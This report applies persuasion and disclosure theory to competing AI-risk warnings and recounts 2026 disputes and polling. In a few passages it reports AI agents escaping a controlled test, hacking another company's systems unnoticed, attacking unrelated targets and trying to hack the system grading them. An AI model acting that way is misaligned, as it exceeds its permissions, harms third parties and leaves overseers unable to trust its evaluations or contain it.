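# Competition among warners about AI danger: when rival signals reveal the truth and when they hide it

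## Warnings as signals, and what a single warner can get away with

Competition among warners about AI danger arises when several parties with a stake in the outcome give the public conflicting accounts of how dangerous AI is. These parties include AI companies, safety researchers, critics of the technology and governments. The public usually cannot examine the systems, so it has to decide what to do based on what the warners choose to show it. Economists study such situations under the name of persuasion, or information design. They ask how much a decision-maker can learn from people who care more about what she decides than about whether she understands the facts, and whether she learns more when those people oppose one another. The baseline for comparison is a single warner, and in the simplest such case the decision-maker gains nothing from listening.

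### Senders, receivers and signals

A *sender* supplies information in the hope of changing what an audience, the *receiver*, does. If an AI company publishes a safety test of its new model and a legislature then votes on whether to restrict such models, the company is the sender and the legislature is the receiver. A *warner* is a sender who supplies information about AI danger, whether to alarm or to reassure. Regardless of the truth, an *alarm-leaning* sender wants the receiver to act against the danger, and a *reassurance-leaning* sender wants the receiver not to act. Both types are simplifications. A researcher who often raises the alarm is not alarm-leaning if she would gladly report that a model is harmless when her tests show it.

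The receiver wants to know the state of the world, which in the examples below is either that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. Her *prior* is the probability she gives to danger before any evidence arrives. A *signal* is a test, study or report whose result depends, perhaps noisily, on the true state. Suppose outside testers try to get a model to help plan an attack on a power grid, and every dangerous model fails this test but so do half of the safe ones. A legislator with a prior of 0.2 sees a failure. Dangerous models make up 0.2 of all cases and safe models that fail make up 0.4, so a third of failures come from dangerous models. Her *posterior*, the probability she gives to danger after seeing the signal, is therefore one third. If the model had passed, her posterior would be zero.

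Her average belief in danger after the test equals her prior of 0.2. Failures come up 60% of the time and raise her belief to one third, while passes lower it to zero, and 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves that this averaging is the only limit that rational updating puts on a sender who designs the test. No design can raise a rational receiver's belief in danger on average, but the sender can choose any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, and some distributions make the action it wants far more likely than others.

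Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* (2011) compares signals using an ordering that goes back to David Blackwell's 1953 work. One set of signals is *more informative* than another if it spreads the receiver's posteriors further from the prior, so that no decision-maker, whatever her aims, would prefer the other. Two independent attack tests on the same model are more informative than one of them alone. Many pairs can't be ranked. For example, a test that catches every dangerous model but flags many safe ones is neither more nor less informative than one that never flags a safe model but misses some dangerous ones.

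The upper limit is *full revelation*, where the receiver learns the true state. Kamenica and Gentzkow define the state as the result of the most informative test the sender could run, so full revelation is possible for AI even though nobody has a test that settles whether a model will do harm. It means that a regulator learns whatever a company's best available evaluation would show, though she may still be wrong about the future.

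### Three kinds of communication

The value of a warning depends on what the sender can promise beforehand and on what the receiver can check afterwards.

In *Bayesian persuasion* the sender commits in advance to a public test. An AI developer might announce, before training a model, which evaluation it will run, what counts as a failure, and that it will publish the result either way. The developer controls the design of the test but not the outcome. Commitment of this kind is a strong assumption, and Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples where it roughly holds. American prosecutors must hand over material evidence that favours the accused, and the major medical journals will consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone.

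In *verifiable disclosure*, the sender already holds evidence and can withhold it but not forge it. For example, a company that has run dangerous-capability tests internally may choose which logs to give a regulator, who can check them. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that withholding can fail. The sender with the most favourable evidence shows it, so the receiver infers that a silent sender has something less favourable. The sender with the next best evidence then shows it too, and so on, until the receiver takes silence to mean the worst. This argument requires the receiver to know that the evidence exists. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) recounts later work which found that the argument fails when the receiver is unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that it has none. A regulator who does not know whether a company ever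 ran a given test can infer little from the missing result.

The last kind is *cheap talk*, which the receiver cannot check and which has no direct consequences for the sender. Examples are a chief executive telling an interviewer that the next model is perfectly safe, and a campaigner telling another that it could end civilisation. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which introduced the standard model, showed that such talk can carry more information the closer the two parties' interests are. It carries none when the sender wants the same action in every state. If the word "danger" moved the policymaker, an alarm-leaning sender would always say it, so she would have no reason to listen. Real statements often fall between cheap talk and checkable evidence, because lying has some downside for the sender. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* therefore treats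 disclosure and cheap talk as the two ends of a continuum.

### An alarm that is right half the time

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth, and a judge wants the right verdict. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor can design an investigation that leads her to convict 60% of the time, even though she knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. The same reasoning applies to a warning about AI.

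Suppose a policymaker thinks there is a 20% chance that a new class of models is dangerous. She acts, for example by restricting their release, if she believes the chance is at least 50%. This threshold means she considers a needless restriction as bad as a missed danger. Without a sender, she never acts, so she is wrong in the 20% of cases where the models are dangerous.

Suppose a single alarm-leaning sender chooses a test and commits to publishing its result. A perfectly accurate test would make the policymaker act 20% of the time. The sender can get her to act more often with a less accurate test that sounds the alarm in every dangerous case and in a quarter of the safe ones. Dangerous cases then contribute 0.2 to the frequency of alarms and safe cases contribute 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, so the alarm sounds 40% of the time. Half of those alarms are correct, so the policymaker's posterior on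 hearing one is exactly 0.5, and she acts. When the alarm doesn't sound, she knows the models are safe.

The sender cannot make her act more often. If the alarm sounded in a third of safe cases, hearing it would raise her belief that there is danger to only about 0.43, and she would ignore it. No other design would do better, because her beliefs must average 0.2 and she acts only at 0.5 or above, so she can act at most 0.2/0.5, or 40%, of the time.

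She now misses no dangers, but she acts needlessly in 20% of all cases, so she is wrong as often as she was with no information. If she strictly preferred to act after an alarm, the sender could add a few more false alarms and she would still act. The sender therefore adds them until following the alarm is worth no more to her than ignoring it. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) describes the general pattern, in which the gains from better information go mainly to a sender who faces no competition.

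The alarm still carries information that a different receiver could use. Suppose she fears a missed danger nine times as much as a needless restriction, so she acts whenever she puts the probability of danger above 0.1. At a prior of 0.2, she would act by default. In the 60% of cases where the warner stays silent, she would learn that she can safely stop.

### The lone reassurer

A reassurance-leaning sender facing the original policymaker has an easier task, because it wants her not to act and at 0.2 she already doesn't. Any test could only leave her decision unchanged or frighten her into acting, so the sender gains nothing by running one. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that a sender cannot benefit from persuasion when there is no information it would wish to share. So this sender stays silent, the policymaker never acts, and she is again wrong 20% of the time.

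The Grossman and Milgrom argument doesn't guarantee that a company will disclose an alarming test result. A company with a clean result gains nothing by publishing if nobody was going to restrict it anyway. If companies with clean results stay quiet, outsiders can't infer from another company's silence that its result was alarming.

| What the policymaker hears | She acts | Needless action | Missed danger | All mistakes |
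|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| An alarm-leaning sender's chosen test | 40% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| A reassurance-leaning sender, who says nothing | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Full revelation | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Which sender can stay silent depends on the prior probability of danger. If the prior is 0.6, the policymaker acts by default, so the reassurance-leaning sender has to change her mind and the alarm-leaning one doesn't need to send a signal. The reassurance-leaning sender's best test gives the all-clear in every safe case and in just under two thirds of the dangerous ones, which keeps her belief in danger just below 0.5 when she hears it. She then holds back almost 80% of the time, although she began by thinking danger more likely than not.

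The threshold matters as much. Suppose the policymaker considers a missed danger three times as bad as a needless restriction, so she acts once she puts the probability of danger at 0.25. With the prior back at 0.2, an alarm-leaning sender can sound the alarm 80% of the time, including in three quarters of safe cases, and she will still act on it. Her caution is reasonable, but it gives a lone alarm-leaning sender more room to exaggerate.

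### How much the sender must be able to promise

These results assume that the sender can fully commit. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, work through the prosecutor example without that assumption. The prosecutor gets no convictions with cheap talk, 30% with a fully informative investigation, and 60%, as before, with a committed noisy one. In the AI example, the policymaker acts 0%, 20% and 40% of the time, respectively. The sender can't get more than 40%, because no other form of communication does better for the sender than committed persuasion.

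Most warners fall somewhere in between, announcing a procedure that they may or may not follow. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) models this with a commitment level, the probability that the sender's announced plan stands. Otherwise, the sender learns the state and can secretly change what it reports. An alarm-leaning sender whose reports nobody can check sounds the alarm whenever it gets the chance to revise. The policymaker tolerates false alarms in at most a quarter of safe cases, so she ignores the sender altogether if its commitment level is below 0.75.

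The result reverses when evidence can be checked. A sender who can withhold evidence but not lie, and who has little power to commit in advance, will prove danger whenever it finds it, so the policymaker learns the truth from what the sender shows or withholds. In the same example, she learns the full truth as long as the commitment level is below 0.8. Above that, the sender can commit to being vague and starts to regain its advantage. For this policymaker, the best lone alarm-leaning warner is therefore one who knows the facts, cannot forge evidence and cannot commit in advance to what it will reveal.

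Fréchette and colleagues tested these predictions on 384 people in a New York University laboratory, where senders earned money if receivers guessed that a ball drawn from an urn was red. As predicted, greater commitment made communication more informative when senders could lie and less informative when they could only withhold information. The theory also predicts that the two rules give the same result under full commitment, but receivers got more information under the rule against lying. Some senders seemed unable to exploit commitment and behaved as if they had none. This is some evidence that real senders gain less than the formula allows, though these senders were students playing for a couple of dollars a round, and a company's lawyers may gain more.

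A developer could also honour its promise to publish one test while quietly running others. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, consider a more extreme case, in which the sender does all its testing in private and publishes whichever genuine results it likes. Under fairly general conditions, it can still do as well as with full commitment. Using the numbers above, suppose the sender can run one test with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8 and so on, and the policymaker does not know how many. Each test flags every dangerous model and one safe model in seven. The sender repeats the test as often as it can and publishes an alarm if it ever gets one. Taken at face value, a published alarm would put the chance of danger at about 64%. But the repeated attempts raise the share of safe cases with an alarm from a seventh to a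 quarter, so a policymaker who allows for them puts the chance at 50%. She still acts, so the outcome is the same as in the original example.

Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, find circumstances in which suspicion does hurt the sender. Their sender commits to one public test and may then run further private ones. If the policymaker can only act or not act, her suspicion about the private tests does no harm, because an alarm already gets the sender everything it wants. It can do harm if she also has a middle option. Suppose she imposes a reporting duty when she puts the probability of danger at one third, and a ban when she puts it at two thirds. The sender's best public test may aim only for the reporting duty and leave her at exactly one third. She will then expect a sender that can run more tests to run a decisive one in private and publish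 it only if it shows danger. When nothing more appears, she takes that as mild evidence of safety, her estimate falls below one third, and she imposes nothing. This happens because she doesn't know how many tests the sender could have run. If she knew the number, the sender could avoid the problem by showing her all of them. Her suspicion would be reasonable, as Dai and colleagues cite a finding that only about 41% of 4,209 clinical trials met the one-year deadline for submitting results under United States law.

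### Alarmism and false reassurance

These examples give a fairly precise meaning to two accusations that warners make against each other. *Alarmism* is raising the alarm in a case that the sender could have shown to be safe. The alarm-leaning sender above does this in a quarter of safe cases. *False reassurance* is leaving the receiver inactive in a case that the sender could have shown to be dangerous, whether by issuing an all-clear or by never running the test. At a prior of 0.2, the reassurance-leaning sender does this in every dangerous case by staying silent.

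Both definitions depend on what the sender could have found out. A false alarm doesn't prove alarmism, because an honest warner who runs the best available test will sometimes raise one too. The public may not make that distinction, and warners know it. Across ten studies with 5,342 participants, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, found people reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks because they expected to be blamed for alarmism and waste if nothing happened. *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, prompted by the World Health Organization's problem of alerting its members to pandemics, adds that concern to the theory by having the agency weigh the response it wants today against its reputation for accuracy. In the one-shot example, a false alarm does the sender no harm, so 40% is the most a lone alarm-leaning warner could achieve, and a warner with a reputation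 to protect might stay well below that.

A policymaker who hears from only one sender is wrong one time in five, either acting needlessly (with the first sender) or missing a danger (with the second). An old tradition in law and politics, which underlies both free speech and the adversarial trial, holds that she should listen to both. A rival who wants the opposite decision and can run its own tests might expose the padding in the other side's test. But it might do just as well by keeping quiet, so she may not learn more by listening to both.

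## Who warned and who reassured in the autumn of 2026

In the second half of 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies told the public that their own systems were becoming dangerous, although companies with a product to sell would seem more likely to reassure. The US president called the danger a hoax, and other critics trusted neither side. Pollsters questioned Americans before and during the dispute, so the polls give some idea of how an audience responds when its warners disagree.

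### The July statement

The sequence began in late July with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of development. They were asking for the means to slow down later, but news coverage made the request sound stronger. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow development so that safety measures could catch up.

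The statement had support from management. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). When the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on 28 July, it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories and OpenAI 330, together about three quarters of the total.

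The signatories were also addressing one another's employers. They wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that the companies may need ways to coordinate. A company that privately favours slowing down benefits from learning that its rivals do too, even if the public learns nothing new.

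Over the summer, OpenAI had also revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company had noticed at first, as Lange (2026) recounts in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Congressman Josh Gottheimer cited break-outs by OpenAI and Anthropic models when he backed the July letter, which by then had more than 1,300 signatures, according to his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

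### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The post had 172 million views when Mok (2026) reproduced it in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had said much the same before without such an effect.

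Coxon did report what his colleagues said in private, which outsiders couldn't observe. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before 2030, that this was not a marketing stunt, and that many executives soften their language for the press. About an hour and a half later, Evan Hubinger publicly confirmed the belief. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. He personally put the risk of human extinction from AI over the next ten years above 10%. He also defended Anthropic, saying it was trying its best, though it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

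Hubinger's reply is good evidence that people at Anthropic hold this belief, but much weaker evidence that the belief is true. Neither man published a test result with his post. Mok complained that even the best-placed experts were relying on personal estimates that attached a seemingly arbitrary percentage to an equally arbitrary period. Their posts were therefore close to cheap talk. Coxon did leave his job, which should make him more believable than someone who warns and stays, but how much more depends on what he gave up.

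### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei went further than the July statement on 12 September, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that was grading it. Amodei conceded that the incident did minimal economic damage, but he worried that in 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

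Amodei's plan had three steps, and he committed Anthropic only to the first, which was to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, though some of this would need government help because of legal obstacles. The third was to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He said pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of the time. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

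Three rivals replied the same day, according to an Axios timeline that Mok quotes, and their endorsements differed:

- Elon Musk, whose SpaceX now includes the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. He had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. His three words committed his company to nothing.
- Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", which endorses the aim and leaves the method open. In an interview released that day he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.
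- Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said that the direction was correct but that the details needed working through. He also pointed to his own company's proposal for an industry-wide standards body.

OpenAI later said it had recently paused training its most advanced models, and its representatives said they had discussed a pause with Anthropic and Google (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). Coxon wanted a pause on development. The chief executives agreed on the word "pacing", which could mean anything from a pause to ordinary development with on-site inspectors.

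### Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump at first rejected both the warning and the remedy. He dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

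China's government was just as dismissive, for the opposite reason. Its Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, and Beijing described the calls for a slowdown as part of a Cold War playbook. Trump said the warnings helped China, but Beijing had reason not to welcome them. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, and he presented pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead. Each government could therefore treat the warning as a move by the other side without discussing whether the danger was real.

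On 5 October the Republican senator Bernie Moreno sent Amodei a letter accusing him of an "alarmist approach". Moreno asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘Panic-inducing’*. He wrote that investors were discussing a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, about 42 times the company's revenue. He wanted Amodei to talk more about national security and how AI can defend against the threats he described.

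The administration's message was changing by then. Trump had ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". On 4 October he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the national intelligence director Jay Clayton, according to the *Washington Examiner*. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

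Within about two months, the president went from calling the danger invented to calling it manageable, but the action he preferred changed much less. A sender who leans toward reassurance would behave this way, dropping a claim the audience no longer accepts while still arguing for inaction. So would a president who sincerely believes that the risk is modest and that losing to China would be worse.

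### Critics of both sides

Some critics accepted that AI is dangerous but didn't want the companies to define the danger. One was Evan Greer, who directs Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare. In the group's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), Greer said the public can't really trust anything industry leaders say, but should believe their warning that the technology is dangerous. She wanted Congress to regulate AI strictly, on the advice of independent experts and the communities most affected, without entrenching the largest companies.

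Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction distracts from existing risks, such as military AI systems that are "already used to kill people". Her point applies even if every warner is sincere, because the public has limited attention and a company would rather discuss a future catastrophe than its current contracts.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei isn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf also argues that every proposal in Amodei's essay would benefit Anthropic, and that inspectors without government authority would either be outmatched or end up working for the companies they inspect.

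Moreno and Karpf both cite the listing but draw different conclusions. Moreno thinks the warnings are hard to reconcile with an invitation to invest. Analysts who spoke to the Associated Press thought the companies were presenting themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital. Warnings are more credible if they frighten investors away, because they then cost the company money. If they attract investors, an insincere company would issue them too. The reported valuation doesn't show which effect the warnings had, because nobody knows what it would have been without them.

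Whether the policymaker from the earlier examples acts on a company's warning can depend on what she believes about its motives. Her prior is 20% and her threshold for acting is 50%. Suppose she thinks the company would warn her 80% of the time if its models were dangerous and 10% of the time if they were safe. A warning then raises her belief to 67%, and she acts. If she raises the 10% to 60% because she thinks the company benefits from warning, her belief rises only to 25%, and she does nothing.

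### What each sender wants and stands to lose

The table lists the main groups' interests. Entries marked D are documented in the senders' own statements or in the reporting above, and those marked I are inferred from the sender's position. "Independent evaluators" are outside testers such as METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident. Amodei names METR as a candidate for the access he proposes.

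| Sender | Action it wants | Gain from being believed | Evidence only it holds | Cost of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers who warn | D: common standards, outside evaluators, a slower pace | I: rules close to their own practice; a name for caution before a share sale | D: training processes and internal systems | I: lost sales if they slow down needlessly; blame and lawsuits if they don't and harm follows |
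| Departing employees | D: a slowdown or a pause | I: influence; vindication for leaving | D: what colleagues say in private | I: standing with former colleagues and future employers |
| Independent evaluators | I: access to models, and rules that require testing | I: funding and influence | D: first-hand findings from their own investigations | I: their reputation for accuracy |
| Critics of present harms | D: strict regulation that the companies do not write | I: support for campaigns they already run | I: accounts from people whom AI has harmed | I: credibility, if they drew attention away from a larger danger |
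| Opponents of regulation | D: no slowdown; more talk of AI's benefits | I: continued investment and growth | I: little that others lack | I: blame after a disaster, perhaps long after leaving office |
| US government | D: a lead over China, without robust regulation | I: credit for economic growth | D: results of federal model tests; I: intelligence on Chinese AI | I: votes, and national security if the danger is real |
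| Other governments (China) | D: an end to what it calls fearmongering and confrontation | I: freedom from limits designed to preserve an American lead | I: knowledge of Chinese developers' models | I: exposure to the same accidents |

Senders announce what they want, so most of the desired actions are documented. They seldom say what they would gain, so the gains are inferred, as are the consequences of error. Those consequences are also mostly distant. False reassurance may take years to expose, and a slowdown that prevents a disaster looks the same afterwards as one that was never needed.

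The US government is both a sender and the receiver that the July signatories addressed. It already tests some companies' models through a small federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These tests give it its own source of information, which the public lacks, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on what the companies tell it.

### What the public believed

Many Americans were uneasy about AI well before September. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 50% a year earlier. In March, 55% told Quinnipiac University's pollsters that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

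The autumn's warnings barely moved these general attitudes, although 69% of the respondents in Lange's report had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. Quinnipiac repeated its question in September, for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 53% expected more harm than good. The share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change that sampling error could explain. In July YouGov found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC got 64% on a similar question in the poll behind Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

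Fear of extinction may have risen more than these broad questions can show. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll of over 2,000 adults in which about two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Each poll measured opinion only once. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* makes a longer comparison, in which concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. That gap opened over three years, so events in the autumn alone can't explain it.

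Democrats and Republicans may also have moved in opposite directions while the totals stayed stable. In YouGov's July poll, 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. By October, the Associated Press and NORC found that about three quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans said it was developing too fast. Different pollsters asked the two questions, so the comparison is rough, but the change is consistent with Democrats listening to the alarm and Republicans to the president. Still, 60% of Trump voters in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, so his reassurance had not persuaded most of them on that point.

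Support for action depends heavily on the choices pollsters offer. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify an outright pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. The public also shares some of Shoker's priorities. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% named people using AI to harm humanity and 33% named AI agents acting on their own.

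In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Yet only 26% of the Politico sample thought those leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. These results are compatible, because a person who expects a company to praise its product may distrust it in general and still take notice when it says the product could kill her. She may also have believed in the danger already. In August, Amodei had acknowledged that people distrust the industry's promises too, writing in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026) that most people find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive.

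These polls measure how much people trust AI companies, not how the warnings changed that trust. For the government, AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) did find a change. Trust in federal information had fallen since 2024 on a range of major issues, and less than half of adults trusted information from government agencies. In the October poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Leodex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that in a survey by Anthropic, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts. Independent experts were thus more trusted messengers than the companies, but they can examine a company's unreleased models only if the company gives them access.

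## The case that opposed warners force the truth out

The usual argument for hearing both sides of a dispute is that each side has a reason to publish what the other would leave out. Economists have worked out when this argument holds. In the most favourable case, the policymaker from the earlier examples goes from being wrong 20% of the time to never being wrong.

### When both sides hold the evidence

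In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) studied evidence that a sender can withhold but not forge. The full truth comes out if, whatever it is, at least one informed sender wants it known.

Suppose a company and a campaign group have both seen the result of a decisive test on a new model. The group will show the policymaker the result if the model is dangerous, and the company can show her if it is safe. Neither gains by hiding an unfavorable result, because the other will reveal it. The company may not publish a safe result if the policymaker is already inclined not to act, but she can then infer from the group's silence that the model is safe.

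Grossman and Milgrom's argument implies that a lone company's evidence can also come out, but only if the policymaker knows that the company ran the test and which results it would like to hide. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that a policymaker who is this well informed and sceptical may not need competition. Competition is more useful to a naive policymaker, provided the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed. With a prior of 0.2, she can take whatever she sees at face value and infer nothing from silence. She acts if the group shows her danger and otherwise does nothing, and she is right in both cases. If both senders were companies that wanted to avoid restrictions, neither would show her the alarming result, and she would have to be sceptical of their silence.

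### Two rivals who can run any test

In that model the evidence already exists, but senders who can choose their tests have more ways to mislead. The lone alarm-leaning sender designed its test to give just enough false alarms that an alarm left the policymaker's probability of danger at 0.5, and she acted 40% of the time.

A reassurance-leaning sender now joins, and it can also run any public test, including a follow-up on models that have set off the alarm. Half of the alarms are false, so a perfectly accurate follow-up would halve how often she acts. A much weaker test serves this sender better. It conclusively identifies 4% of the dangerous models and finds nothing in the rest or in any safe model. The follow-up therefore finds nothing 98% of the time, and when it does, her belief that the model is dangerous falls from 0.5 to about 0.49 and she doesn't act. She now acts in fewer than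 1% of all cases.

The alarm-leaning sender can reply with another weak test that clears 4% of the safe models still under suspicion. The receiver's belief about the remaining models returns to 0.5, and she acts on them again. The reassurance-leaning sender then wants a further test, and so on.

The formal model has no such sequence of moves, because the senders choose their tests simultaneously. But in equilibrium neither can want to add anything to what the two tests together reveal, and that rules out every uncertain belief:

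- At any belief *x* strictly between 0 and 0.5, she doesn't act. The alarm-leaning sender gains by splitting the belief into 0 and 0.5, which makes her act with probability 2*x*. At 0.3, for example, she would act 60% of the time.
- At any belief *x* from 0.5 up to but not including 1, she acts. The reassurance-leaning sender gains by splitting the belief into 1 and a value just under 0.5, which stops her with a probability of almost 2(1 − *x*). At 0.8 that is almost 40%.

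Only the beliefs 0 and 1 remain, so the policymaker learns the truth even though neither sender set out to inform her. She acts in exactly the 20% of cases where the models are dangerous.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, prove that equilibria can be identified by checking each sender separately when every sender can run any test and correlate it with its rivals' tests. Let *v*(*μ*) be a sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds belief *μ*, and *V*(*μ*) the highest expected payoff the sender could get by running a further test from that belief. An outcome is an equilibrium exactly when *v*(*μ*) = *V*(*μ*) for every sender at every belief the receiver may end up with. This equality holds for the alarm-leaning sender at 0 and from 0.5 upwards, and for the reassurance-leaning sender below 0.5 and at 1. It holds for both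 only at 0 and 1, so the receiver must end up with one of those two beliefs in any equilibrium.

In the example of the prosecutor and the judge, the same method shows that full revelation is the only equilibrium once a defence lawyer can also investigate.

But real opponents may share some interests. Gentzkow and Kamenica vary the trial so that the defendant is a confessed terrorist and the only question is whether the CIA obtained the confession by torture. Both lawyers would rather not help terrorist groups learn how the CIA interrogates people. Opposed AI warners might both worry that published tests would show attackers which models are useful to them. Suppose each warner gets a payoff of 1 for winning the policymaker's decision, plus *cμ*(1 − *μ*) for keeping attackers uncertain, where *c* is the weight each puts on secrecy. The surviving beliefs are then those at or below 1/2 − 1/√*c*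 and those at or above 1/2 + 1/√*c*.

If *c* is 4 or less, the senders still reveal everything. If *c* is 6.25, they can leave the policymaker with a belief of 0.1 or 0.9, and she is wrong 10% of the time. If *c* is 16, they can leave her with any belief up to 0.25, so at a prior of 0.2 both can stay silent and she is wrong 20% of the time, as if she had heard from nobody. Two warners may therefore be strongly opposed over a decision and still leave the policymaker no better informed, if both care enough about secrecy.

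### The matching condition

In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica look for a guarantee that holds whatever the senders want. They compare rivalry with the *collusive outcome*, the information that senders would release if they jointly maximised their combined payoff. The guarantee depends on Blackwell-connectedness, which this report calls the *matching condition*. This condition holds when each sender, whatever the others send, can alone produce any more informative outcome that all the senders could produce together.

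Their Proposition 1 assumes at least two senders and a single collusive outcome. Under those assumptions, the collusive outcome can never be more informative than an equilibrium outcome, whatever the senders' preferences, if and only if the matching condition holds.

Gentzkow and Kamenica explain the idea with a game. Each player picks a whole number, zero or higher, and everyone's payoff depends only on the total. Suppose the players would jointly choose a total of 10 but have settled on 6. Since 10 gives them a higher combined payoff, at least one player must prefer it to 6. That player can add 4 without anyone's help, so 6 is not an equilibrium.

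Information works the same way under the matching condition. If collusion would reveal more than rivalry does, some sender must prefer the collusive outcome, and it can supply the missing information itself. The others can't stop it, because a sender can add to what others reveal but can't take anything away. Together, the rivals may reveal more than they would like, just as the players may overshoot 10, but they can't settle on revealing less than they would under collusion.

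The "only if" half covers what happens when the condition fails. There is then some more informative outcome that one sender cannot reach, given what the others are sending. If that sender wants that outcome above all and the others are indifferent, collusion would produce it, but rivalry may not. The condition is therefore the weakest one that protects the receiver whatever the senders' motives, which makes it useful for AI, where the motives are in dispute.

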